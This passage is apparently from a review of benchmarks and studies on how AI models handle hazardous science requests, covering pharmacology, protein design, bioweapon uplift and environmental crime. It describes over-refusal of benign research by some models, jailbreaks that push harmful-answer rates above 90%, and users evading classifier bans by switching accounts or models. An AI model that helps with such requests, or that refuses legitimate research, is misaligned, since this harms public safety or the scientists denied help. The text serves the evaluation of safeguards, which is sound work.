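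| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Mean of all 26 | 45.7% | 41.7% | 55.5% | 68.4% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 50.2% |

Pharmacology had the highest violation rate in 24 of the 26 models. Medicine came second on average, while the other four sciences were within about four percentage points of one another. GPT-4.1 violated the policy almost three times as often in pharmacology as in chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 had a much smaller gap, but only because its violation rate was high in all six sciences.

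Few of the models had rates near the overall mean of about 50%. Seven were below 25%, and nine were above 70%. The lowest rate was 10.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode on. As in the previous section's tests, some developers had clearly prevented many failures that others had not.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models did worse in pharmacology because earlier safety tests had covered it less than biology and chemistry. That is plausible, but the six sets of requests differ in other ways. Many controlled drugs have accepted medical uses, and the medical terms include ordinary illnesses and parts of the body. A model therefore has more reason to treat a question about a medicine as well-intentioned than a question about an explosive.

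The violations differ in seriousness too. GPT-4.1 classed 37.1% of the requests as misuse writing, the largest category, and 24.1% as requests for instructions or procedures. The grader counted promoting a harmful practice as a violation even if the answer contained no technical instructions. A misleading health leaflet and a working synthesis route therefore count equally, and a science with more misuse-writing requests could have a higher violation rate without posing more danger.

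### How the choice of requests raises the rates

Before the main test, Jiang and colleagues put candidate requests to three small open-weight models with fairly weak safety training. The researchers dropped a hazardous term's requests if none of the models gave a harmful answer to any of them, reasoning that stronger models would refuse or not know the answer. This creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by how researchers choose their sample.

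Testing a model only on requests that weaker models answer can raise its measured rate of helping with hazardous requests, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a model would help with 100 out of 1,000 hazardous requests, or 10%. If researchers keep only the 200 requests that weaker models answer, and these include 80 of the 100 that the model would help with, its measured rate becomes 80 out of 200, or 40%.

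The size of the effect in SoSBench is unknown because Jiang and colleagues didn't test the main models on the discarded requests. The rates, such as GPT-4.1's 50.3%, also don't measure how often typical science questions get dangerous answers, because most people who ask a chatbot about chemistry or medicine want nothing harmful.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all 26 faced the same requests. The filter could still have biased results against other models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which its three small models came from. Larger Qwen and Gemma models did have high rates, between 72% and 84%. But Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 did about as badly with no model from their families in the filter, and the large Llama models did better, so shared family probably isn't the main explanation. The filter may also have narrowed the gaps between sciences, because it would have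 removed more of the requests that models refuse where safeguards are stronger.

SoSBench's main test did not use jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues criticise the benchmark for wrapping its requests in jailbreaks, but only a separate experiment did this. In that experiment, one jailbreak raised the overall rates of four models from between 25% and 80% to between 93% and 95%. Each model's rate rose to at least 86% in every science, so the jailbreak nearly erased the differences between sciences.

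### Size, reasoning and scientific specialisation

Larger models often had lower violation rates, but the improvement was uneven. In a family of models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the rate fell from 94.8% in the smallest version to 87.8% in a version more than forty times as large. In the Gemma 3 family, the rate stayed roughly flat and rose slightly at the largest size. Jiang and colleagues propose that a larger model gains both knowledge and safety, and that its violation rate stops falling if knowledge grows faster than safety. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Small models may also give harmful-sounding answers that don't work, which a violation rate would count the same as answers that do.

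Reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal. Switching it on cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of harmful responses from 42.7% to 14.1%. Allowing still more reasoning lowered the rate slightly in two models that hide their reasoning, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it in two that show it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3-mini. The grader treated visible reasoning as part of the answer, so longer reasoning gave these models more chances to disclose something harmful.

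Models specialised in a science were no safer than general ones. Six such models had violation rates between 59.3% and 91.5%, and BioMistral, a small biomedical model, had the highest. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because further training on scientific text can weaken refusals a model has already learned, and because developers who start from a base model may add too little safety training.

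Most of the specialised models were much smaller than the general models in the main comparison, which may account for some of the gap. Shining Valiant 2, a specialised version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, allows a fairer comparison. Its rate was 71.8%, compared with 54.5% for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 of the same size. The two don't share exactly the same starting point, so specialisation may not explain all of this difference.

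### The same requests on newer models

Developers have since replaced all the leading models tested in SoSBench. In February 2026, Tong and colleagues published results for 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. They combined SoSBench requests with their own scientific requests, but used only SoSBench requests for medicine, pharmacology and psychology.

Every model again did worst on pharmacology, giving harmful answers to between 51% and 63% of requests, compared with 16% to 33% for medicine and 18% to 29% for psychology. The gap therefore persists with newer models in a different test. But the requests came from the same benchmark, so the particular choice of pharmacology requests, rather than weaker safeguards, could still be producing it.

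The absolute rates of harmful answers differed between the two studies, even for models that both included. Qwen2.5-72B gave harmful answers to 73.4% of psychology requests in the original study and 26.5% in the later one. The percentages that Tong and colleagues report are consistent with samples of only 40 to 50 requests per science, but a difference this large can't be due to chance alone. The grading or the selection of requests must have differed too.

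The 13 models in the later study also had suspiciously similar rates, all averaging between 23% and 29%, while overall rates in the original study ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%. Models with such different safety training shouldn't perform almost identically, so the later figures may depend more on the requests and the grader than on the models.

### Scoring harm in separate parts

A single yes-or-no grade for harm doesn't distinguish a workable answer from one that is confident but wrong, or new information from what any textbook contains. Graders also disagree more about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the results from two grading models had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance.

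SciHazard, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, divides the judgement into parts. It has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 harmless ones in 12 disciplines, including environmental science, agriculture, economics and law as well as the six sciences of SoSBench. Each answer receives a score from this formula:

*harm = severity × answered × (executability + net-new risk) / 8*

Each question has a severity score from 1 to 5. "Answered" is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it didn't. Executability, from 1 to 4, measures whether someone could act on the answer. A grading model lists what a workable answer would need, marks which items are essential, and checks the answer against the list. Net-new risk, also from 1 to 4, measures how far the answer goes beyond public sources. To score it, the grader searches the web for each technical claim and rates how hard it would be to find and combine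 the information.

For a question of severity 4, an answer that omits the critical steps and contains only common knowledge scores 4 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1. A complete answer that uses information almost impossible to find scores 4 × (4 + 4) / 8 = 4. Executability resembles the usable share of answers from the first section, and net-new risk resembles uplift.

Human experts agreed more when they rated executability and net-new risk separately than when they gave a single rating of overall harm. Three doctoral candidates independently assessed each of 173 answers, spending about an hour and a half on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.81 for executability, 0.77 for net-new risk and 0.57 for overall harm. SciHazard's automatic score agreed with the experts' combined score at 0.77, compared with 0.28 for StrongREJECT using the same grading model.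 SciHazard had an advantage in that comparison because its own formula defined the combined score.

Li and colleagues also altered key values in 200 answers so that the procedures would no longer work. With one grading model, the SciHazard score fell by 27%, while a simple overall rating fell by less than 2% and was evidently almost insensitive to the errors. Even the SciHazard score stayed at nearly three-quarters of its original value, although the altered answers would fail in practice.

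The severity formula adds the ratings for workability and novelty, although Li and colleagues argue that an answer must be both workable and new to do real harm. A complete procedure that contains only common knowledge therefore gets 62.5% of the maximum severity score. Multiplying the ratings would give it 25%.

For 17 of the 19 standard models, the published average harm per answer is slightly higher than the formula would allow even if every question had the maximum severity. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute harm.

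### What a refusal rate leaves out

The SciHazard results include several models from 2026. The last column is the share of questions a model answered multiplied by the average harm per answer, as in the formula for usable help in the first section.

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Average harm per answer | Average harm over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
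| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.42 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.95 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.33 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.3% | 15.3% | 2.75 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.78 | 1.44 |

The two models that refused most often, o3 and Grok 4.1 Fast, also gave the most harmful answers when they answered. GPT-5.4 refused fewer than a fifth of hazardous questions, so a test that counted only refusals would rank it among the worst models. But its answers were the least harmful of any standard model, with an average executability of 1.46 out of 4.

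Li and colleagues conclude that high refusal rates don't imply intrinsic safety, but part of the pattern results from how SciHazard calculates average harm per answer. When a model replies to a dangerous question with safe generalities, SciHazard counts the reply as an answer, which lowers the average. If the model refused instead, its refusal rate and average harm per answer would both rise, although users would get no more dangerous information. The total score has the opposite bias, because a useless answer still scores a quarter of the maximum for its severity while a refusal scores zero. GPT-5.4's total therefore probably overstates its harm.

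The harmless questions test more directly whether models react to vocabulary, because they use the same terms as the hazardous questions but ask about detection, protection or emergency treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions and 54.5% of the hazardous ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused the two kinds about equally often. o3 refused hazardous questions almost five times as often as harmless ones, so a model can distinguish them much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 did.

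Specialised models again had no consistent advantage. InternAgent, a scientific research agent, refused only 8.3% of hazardous questions, while Intern-S1-Pro, a general scientific model, refused 68.0% and had a lower total harm score than the average standard model.

Models often refused fewer hazardous questions when they worked inside a deep research agent, a system that plans a search, reads many sources and writes a report. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of hazardous questions by itself and 45.0% as o3 Deep Research. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 12.1% in one open-source research system. On average, the agents' total harm scores were 32.3% higher than those of standard models. One combination of model and research system refused fewer hazardous questions than the model alone but had a lower harm score, because its answers were hardly ever workable. Their average executability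 was 1.02, where the minimum is 1.

SciHazard and SoSBench don't always rank models in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher violation rate than Llama 4 Scout in SoSBench (84.9% against 58.1%) but a lower total harm score in SciHazard (1.33 against 1.81). Desai and colleagues found this kind of disagreement among refusal tests generally.

Li and colleagues report SciHazard results by model but not by discipline, so the results can't yet show whether safeguards are still weakest in pharmacology, or how well they hold in environmental science and agriculture, which SoSBench left out.

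## Why can biology be both heavily guarded and poorly covered?

The UK AI Security Institute counts biological misuse among the best-defended hazard domains, yet the 26 models in SoSBench gave harmful answers to an average of 45.7% of hazardous biology requests. This is partly because some developers guard biology strictly and others hardly at all. A safeguard can also block many biology requests but miss the harmful ones.

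### The same requests put to 19 models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Researchers in this field use computers to plan new proteins or alter existing ones, often as a step towards a medicine.

The prompts form 47 sets of three that share a task but differ in the protein. The benign version uses a human protein with no known security concern. The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that laboratories handle under strict containment, or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. In the dual-use version, the protein is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, it is probably reacting to the risk rather than the type of work. The match isn't perfect, because the prompts in the sample set that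 Weidener and colleagues publish also differ slightly in wording and in the software they mention.

Each model answered every prompt five times. A panel of other language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as a strict refusal if it declined the task or deflected to a different one. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Each is a request for practical instructions with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. Strict safeguards on eight models do little to stop someone who wants a dangerous answer and is willing to try the other eleven.

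Anthropic was the strictest developer, and its four models refused every dual-use prompt. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others (95% interval 5.7 to 77.6). The odds are the probability of a refusal divided by the probability of no refusal.

This figure describes Anthropic's whole product, not just its models' training. On the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every Anthropic refusal came from a content filter. In the main test, 99.8% of its refusals carried the same reason label, which suggests they were a few standard messages rather than judgements about each request. The developer's country made no detectable difference, although the study had too few models to rule one out.

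### Do the refusals fall on the right requests?

Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J to test how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones:

*J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused*

A model that refuses every dangerous request and no benign ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses both equally often has a J of 0, whether it refuses everything or nothing. A negative J means the model refuses benign requests more often than dangerous ones.

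Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 both refused the 15 clearly dangerous prompts on every attempt, but Grok refused 3.0% of benign prompts and Kimi refused 91.5%. Grok's J is 1.000 − 0.030 = 0.970, and Kimi's is 1.000 − 0.915 = 0.085. Kimi's overall refusal rate was twice Grok's, so a ranking by refusal rate would have put Kimi well ahead, even though it was worse at distinguishing dangerous prompts from benign ones.

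The result depends on which requests count as dangerous. The main analysis uses the 47 dual-use prompts instead of the 15 clearly dangerous ones. This choice lowers J to 0.787 for Grok and 0.038 for Kimi, and it affects some other models far more.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J (dual-use) | J (clearly dangerous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
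| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused openly harmful requests but few dual-use ones, so its J is excellent when calculated from the openly harmful prompts and poor when calculated from the dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version as the harder test, but its prompts have a legitimate research context. A protein that binds to a toxin could be a first step towards an antidote, so a model that helps to design one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only expert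 review could separate proper caution from over-refusal here. The version based on openly harmful prompts has a clearer right answer, but it relies on just 15 prompts, which should be the easiest for a filter to catch.

J also gives both kinds of error the same weight. A model that refuses every dangerous request and 30% of benign ones has a J of 0.70, and so does one that refuses 70% of dangerous requests and no benign ones. If the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands, the first model is clearly better.

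Gemini refused few dual-use prompts, but it gave only partial help in 64.3% of its answers to them, hedging or leaving something out. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth. Only about a third of these partial answers cited a safety concern, so many of the caveats may have been ordinary scientific caution. Weidener and colleagues didn't assess whether the partial answers would have been useful.

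### What strict safeguards cost researchers

Over-refusal can grow from one model version to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, which cut J from 0.671 to 0.234. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression with no gain in safety. The change clearly makes the model less useful to researchers, but the test couldn't have detected a safety gain, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt and nobody tried to get around the safeguards. Anthropic seems to have reversed part of the change since. The later Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts and had a J of 0.43 on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, which is run by Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study.

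Refusals of benign requests also depended heavily on the task. With harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Enzyme design produces something that a person could make and use, so there is more reason to filter such requests cautiously. But a scientist working on a human enzyme would find these models almost unusable for design work.

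Refusals may do more damage when a model carries out a project in stages, because one refusal can halt the whole project. If a model had a one-in-three chance of refusing at each of five stages, it would finish only 13% of projects, assuming the refusals were independent. They probably aren't, so this only illustrates how refusals can accumulate. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

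False alarms matter more because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous. A model with Grok 4.20's refusal rates would refuse that request and about 300 harmless ones, while a model with Kimi K2.6's rates would refuse it and about 9,150 harmless ones.

Excessive refusals could do serious harm in public-health work. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from benchmarks like these rather than documented cases of blocked health research.

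Strict safeguards might be justified despite this drawback if they reliably caught dangerous work. Wintermute (2026) tested this with BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards.

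Many of the combinations refused routine work at least as often as the concealed hazards, so their J would be zero or negative. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model began reasoning about the task. In RefusalBench, by contrast, the prompt named the protein and its source, so a filter could react to the name. The filters seem to work much better when the danger is visible in the prompt, which matches results from other tests on explosives and other well-known threats.

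### Dangerous answers in the press

Two newspaper investigations in 2026 described biological answers that safeguards had failed to stop. They concern different groups of people.

According to The Decoder's summary, The Wall Street Journal reported in July that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, which the law didn't require it to do. The company had classed GPT-5 as high-risk at launch because the model might help people with little training create biological hazards, but it lowered that rating in the autumn.

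Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that OpenAI told the Journal most of the requests concerned poisons. Pearl notes that the Journal didn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the requests, but strongly implied that they came from ordinary use rather than safety testing. Scientists and defence experts later reviewed the answers for accuracy and helpfulness. We can't tell from the number of requests how many people meant harm, because curiosity, fiction and research can all prompt such questions.

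In April, a New York Times investigation covered scientists who were testing the models. The Star's syndicated copy, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), begins with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to plan a mass attack. Such tests are meant to find answers like this before release, so this case alone doesn't show that the public could get the same answer. But Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* makes clear that other transcripts, which covered obtaining, making and using biological weapons, came from publicly available models.

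SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) records two further replies, that the testers had used older models and that the answers wouldn't meaningfully increase what an untrained person could do. Experts who read one of the answers found inaccuracies in it. The testers considered the answers alarming, but some scientists quoted in the coverage doubted that chatbots make biological weapons easy to produce.

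Whether the information is public settles only part of the dispute. A model can save someone weeks of work by selecting and organising public facts, but it can also fill gaps with errors that a beginner wouldn't notice. An expert may mentally correct the errors in a plausible answer and supply the missing steps, and so overestimate how useful it would be to a beginner. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

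Poisons and biological weapons also need to be considered separately. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill, which a written answer can't easily provide, but some poisonings take very little skill. If most of the requests to ChatGPT were about poisons, the difficulty of laboratory work offers limited reassurance about those requests.

### What novices achieved on a computer

Experiments with people judge usefulness better than reading transcripts does. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. All the work took place on a computer, which is what "in silico" means.

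Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study's abstract gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer with models to the odds without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Experts using only the internet, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On many tests, however, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices evidently didn't know how to use the models well or when to trust them.

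The study is also a source for the claim that safeguards hardly slow people down. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, but the full analysis shows only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written responses. That figure would include participants who never mentioned safeguards. The published percentages also fit a group of 77 better than any group of 57 or fewer, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

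Zhang and colleagues show that novices could use the models for hours on advanced, security-relevant biology with little interference from safeguards. They also conclude that current safeguards barely reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. That goes beyond the evidence, because the participants were answering test questions, and developers may never have meant to block many such questions.

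### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people do physical work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

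Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The trial mainly measured whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the trial found no significant uplift on this measure.

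On other measures, the group with models tended to do better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In an analysis planned only after seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models were a hindrance, to 2.62.

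So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants had freer access to biological help than ordinary users do. Safeguards therefore can't explain why participants rarely completed the work.

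### How both results can be true

The computer-based study measured whether virology questions were answered correctly, while the trial measured laboratory work, which also requires keeping cells free of contamination and recognising when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach these skills better than reading about it.

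A novice may also struggle to use the information a model provides. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write most biology benchmarks in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know which question to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as participants without them. During the trial, belief that models were helpful fell among participants who had them and rose among those who did not.

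The internet group had eight weeks to find published methods, which may have reduced an advantage that models provide early on. One result from the computer-based study fits this explanation. In its long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the models' advantage disappeared. Novices with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it, which is where the models might have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

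Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' access to specialist knowledge but improved their laboratory results modestly at most. Current models are considerably more capable, so neither study shows the limit of what they can do. In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that it considers its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about newer ones.

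### Scientists who already have the skills

The people in the report's five biological cases were working scientists, so a lack of laboratory skill would be much less of an obstacle for them. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All of them used Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it.

Safeguards had some effect in two of the cases. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. A military institute was to carry out the work on a virus that infects people. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and used more permissive models from other companies for the kinds of request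 that Claude refused. Claude later gave editorial help with papers from the same line of research.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design.

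In the remaining three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, as part of state-supported programmes. One of them told Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports.

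Anthropic says the classifiers allowed the toxin work by design, because they were meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. They weren't meant to cover research on new compounds, which could become either medicines or poisons. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent from highly technical requests, so it can't allow all the beneficial work while blocking all the harmful work.

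The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* presents the cases more dramatically than the evidence allows. According to the article, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. "Blocked" is also only partly accurate, since three of the five projects received substantial help before the company banned the accounts. Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers for breaching its regional rules.

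The cases can't show how common such research is, because Anthropic selected them as notable and could only describe activity it had detected. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

But the cases do show that these classifiers mainly guarded against novices, even though experts are best able to use the answers. The Active Site trial suggests that novices struggle to turn a model's help into laboratory results, while a trained virologist with an equipped laboratory could use the same help immediately. Anthropic has since put broader restrictions on dual-use biology in Claude Fable 5, which none of the five cases involved. Those restrictions cover more of the work that could help a skilled attacker, but they inevitably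 also restrict many legitimate scientists who ask the same questions.

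## What is known about environmental, agricultural and infrastructure sabotage?

Researchers have tested biological safeguards with matched prompts, laboratory trials and reviews of real accounts. They have done much less research on harm to the environment, farming and infrastructure, and the few published studies cover harms that are easily confused with one another.

Environmental crime means breaking rules that protect the environment, such as emissions limits. The offender is often a business trying to save money, and the damage is a side effect.

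Agroterrorism is one form of deliberate damage to ecosystems and farms. *Literature Review Food Security as National Security* (2026) defines it as deliberately introducing a pathogen against crops or livestock, or into the food system, to undermine social and economic stability and spread fear. That definition leaves out someone who ruins a neighbour's harvest from spite, or who destroys a habitat by other means.

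An attack on infrastructure damages systems that many people rely on, such as the electrical grid. People can also harm the environment without meaning to, for example by holding a fireworks display in a fragile mountain habitat.

A model should refuse to help a company hide its pollution or a saboteur damage a farm. But someone planning fireworks near wildlife habitat needs a warning or a better location, and a refusal would do little to help that person or protect the habitat. Refusal rates are therefore a reasonable measure for the three kinds of intentional harm but a poor one for unintended harm.

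Published tests cover environmental crime, unintended harm and, in just two cases, attacks on the electrical grid. There is hardly any public evidence on deliberate damage to ecosystems or farming.

### Environmental crime

Bugaud's comparison of seven domains gives the clearest figures on environmental crime. The five open-weight models gave substantive help with 24.7% of the operational requests (95% interval 17.7% to 32.0%). Llama 3.3 helped with none of them, so the other four must have averaged about 31%.

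Compliance depended heavily on the type of environmental crime. The models complied with 3.3% of requests about emissions and 66.7% of requests about evading regulators. Llama 3.3 never complied, so the other four models must have complied with roughly 83% of the requests about evasion on average. The rate may be high because a request about dealing with regulators can resemble a legal department's ordinary work, but Bugaud didn't test this.

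These two percentages match 1 and 20 answers out of 30, so each type may have had only two scenarios. If so, the gap could reflect those particular requests rather than the two types of crime in general.

The compliance rate for environmental crime falls from 24.7% to 0.7%, the lowest of any domain, when only detailed help counts. On Bugaud's five-point scale for harmful guidance, a 3 or more counts as compliance. Of the 300 answers on environmental crime, 198 got the lowest rating, 28 got a 2, 72 got a 3 and only 2 got a 4 or 5, so raising the threshold to 4 excludes nearly all of the answers that had counted as compliance.

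The models complied with a quarter of the requests on environmental crime, but their help was almost never detailed. Only about 3% of the compliant answers reached the stricter threshold, compared with 12% for trafficking, 37% for election interference and 66% for surveillance. The compliance rate for election interference was almost the same (25.0%), but 28 of its answers scored 4 or 5. Compliance rates alone would have made the two domains look equally well covered.

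The ratings don't show why the answers on environmental crime were so vague. The models may have lacked enough information about industrial processes and environmental law, or their safety training may have led them to leave out specifics. Bugaud capped answers at 2,048 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words), but detailed answers on surveillance were common under the same cap. The scoring guides also differed between domains, so a 4 may have been harder to earn for environmental crime. No specialist checked the answers, so even the two highly rated ones may not have been workable.

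If a lack of knowledge caused the vagueness, the protection will disappear as models improve. If a later model were just as willing to help, but two-thirds of its compliant answers were detailed, as they were for surveillance, it would give detailed help with about 16% of requests instead of 0.7%. Bugaud tested fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so the low figure is reassuring about those models but is only weak evidence about current ones.

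Commercial products complied less often. When Bugaud repeated the test through a coding assistant, four of the five closed models gave no substantive help with environmental crime. The fifth, GPT-5.2, complied 18.5% of the time, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0% to 44.4%.

The interval is wide because Bugaud left out the many requests that content filters had rejected. The published figures are consistent with five compliant answers out of 27, from nine of the 20 scenarios. If filters blocked the other 11 scenarios and Bugaud had counted them as refusals, the rate would have been about 8%. Bugaud calls the estimate exploratory, and it is too uncertain to show that GPT-5.2 is worse than the other products at refusing to help with environmental crime.

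A smaller problem with the low rates is that the assistant returned an empty answer on three separate tries for 22 prompts, all about environmental crime or trafficking. Bugaud counted these as refusals, which is probably right, but a technical fault would look the same.

The environmental part of a second benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* by Tong and colleagues, covers a wider range of harm, with categories for pollution and spills, recycling misconduct, overuse of resources, encroachment on habitats, loss of biodiversity, poor environmental decisions, and the environmental footprint of AI itself. GPT-4o graded the models' answers. When the researchers added jailbreaks, several models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests in more than one category.

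These results show that determined users could get past some models' environmental safeguards. But the categories combine different motives. A company that clears too much forest and a person who wants to destroy it could both fall under "encroachment on habitats", so a score for that category doesn't measure how well a model resists deliberate damage.

### Harm that the user does not intend

In *Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Large Language Models*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models warn about ecological harm without being asked. They picked 70 harmful behaviours from 36 Chinese environmental laws and regulations, all things that ordinary people might do without malice, such as disposing of household waste improperly. They then had a GPT model invent everyday situations that could lead to each behaviour, including private activities, community events and small-business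 projects.

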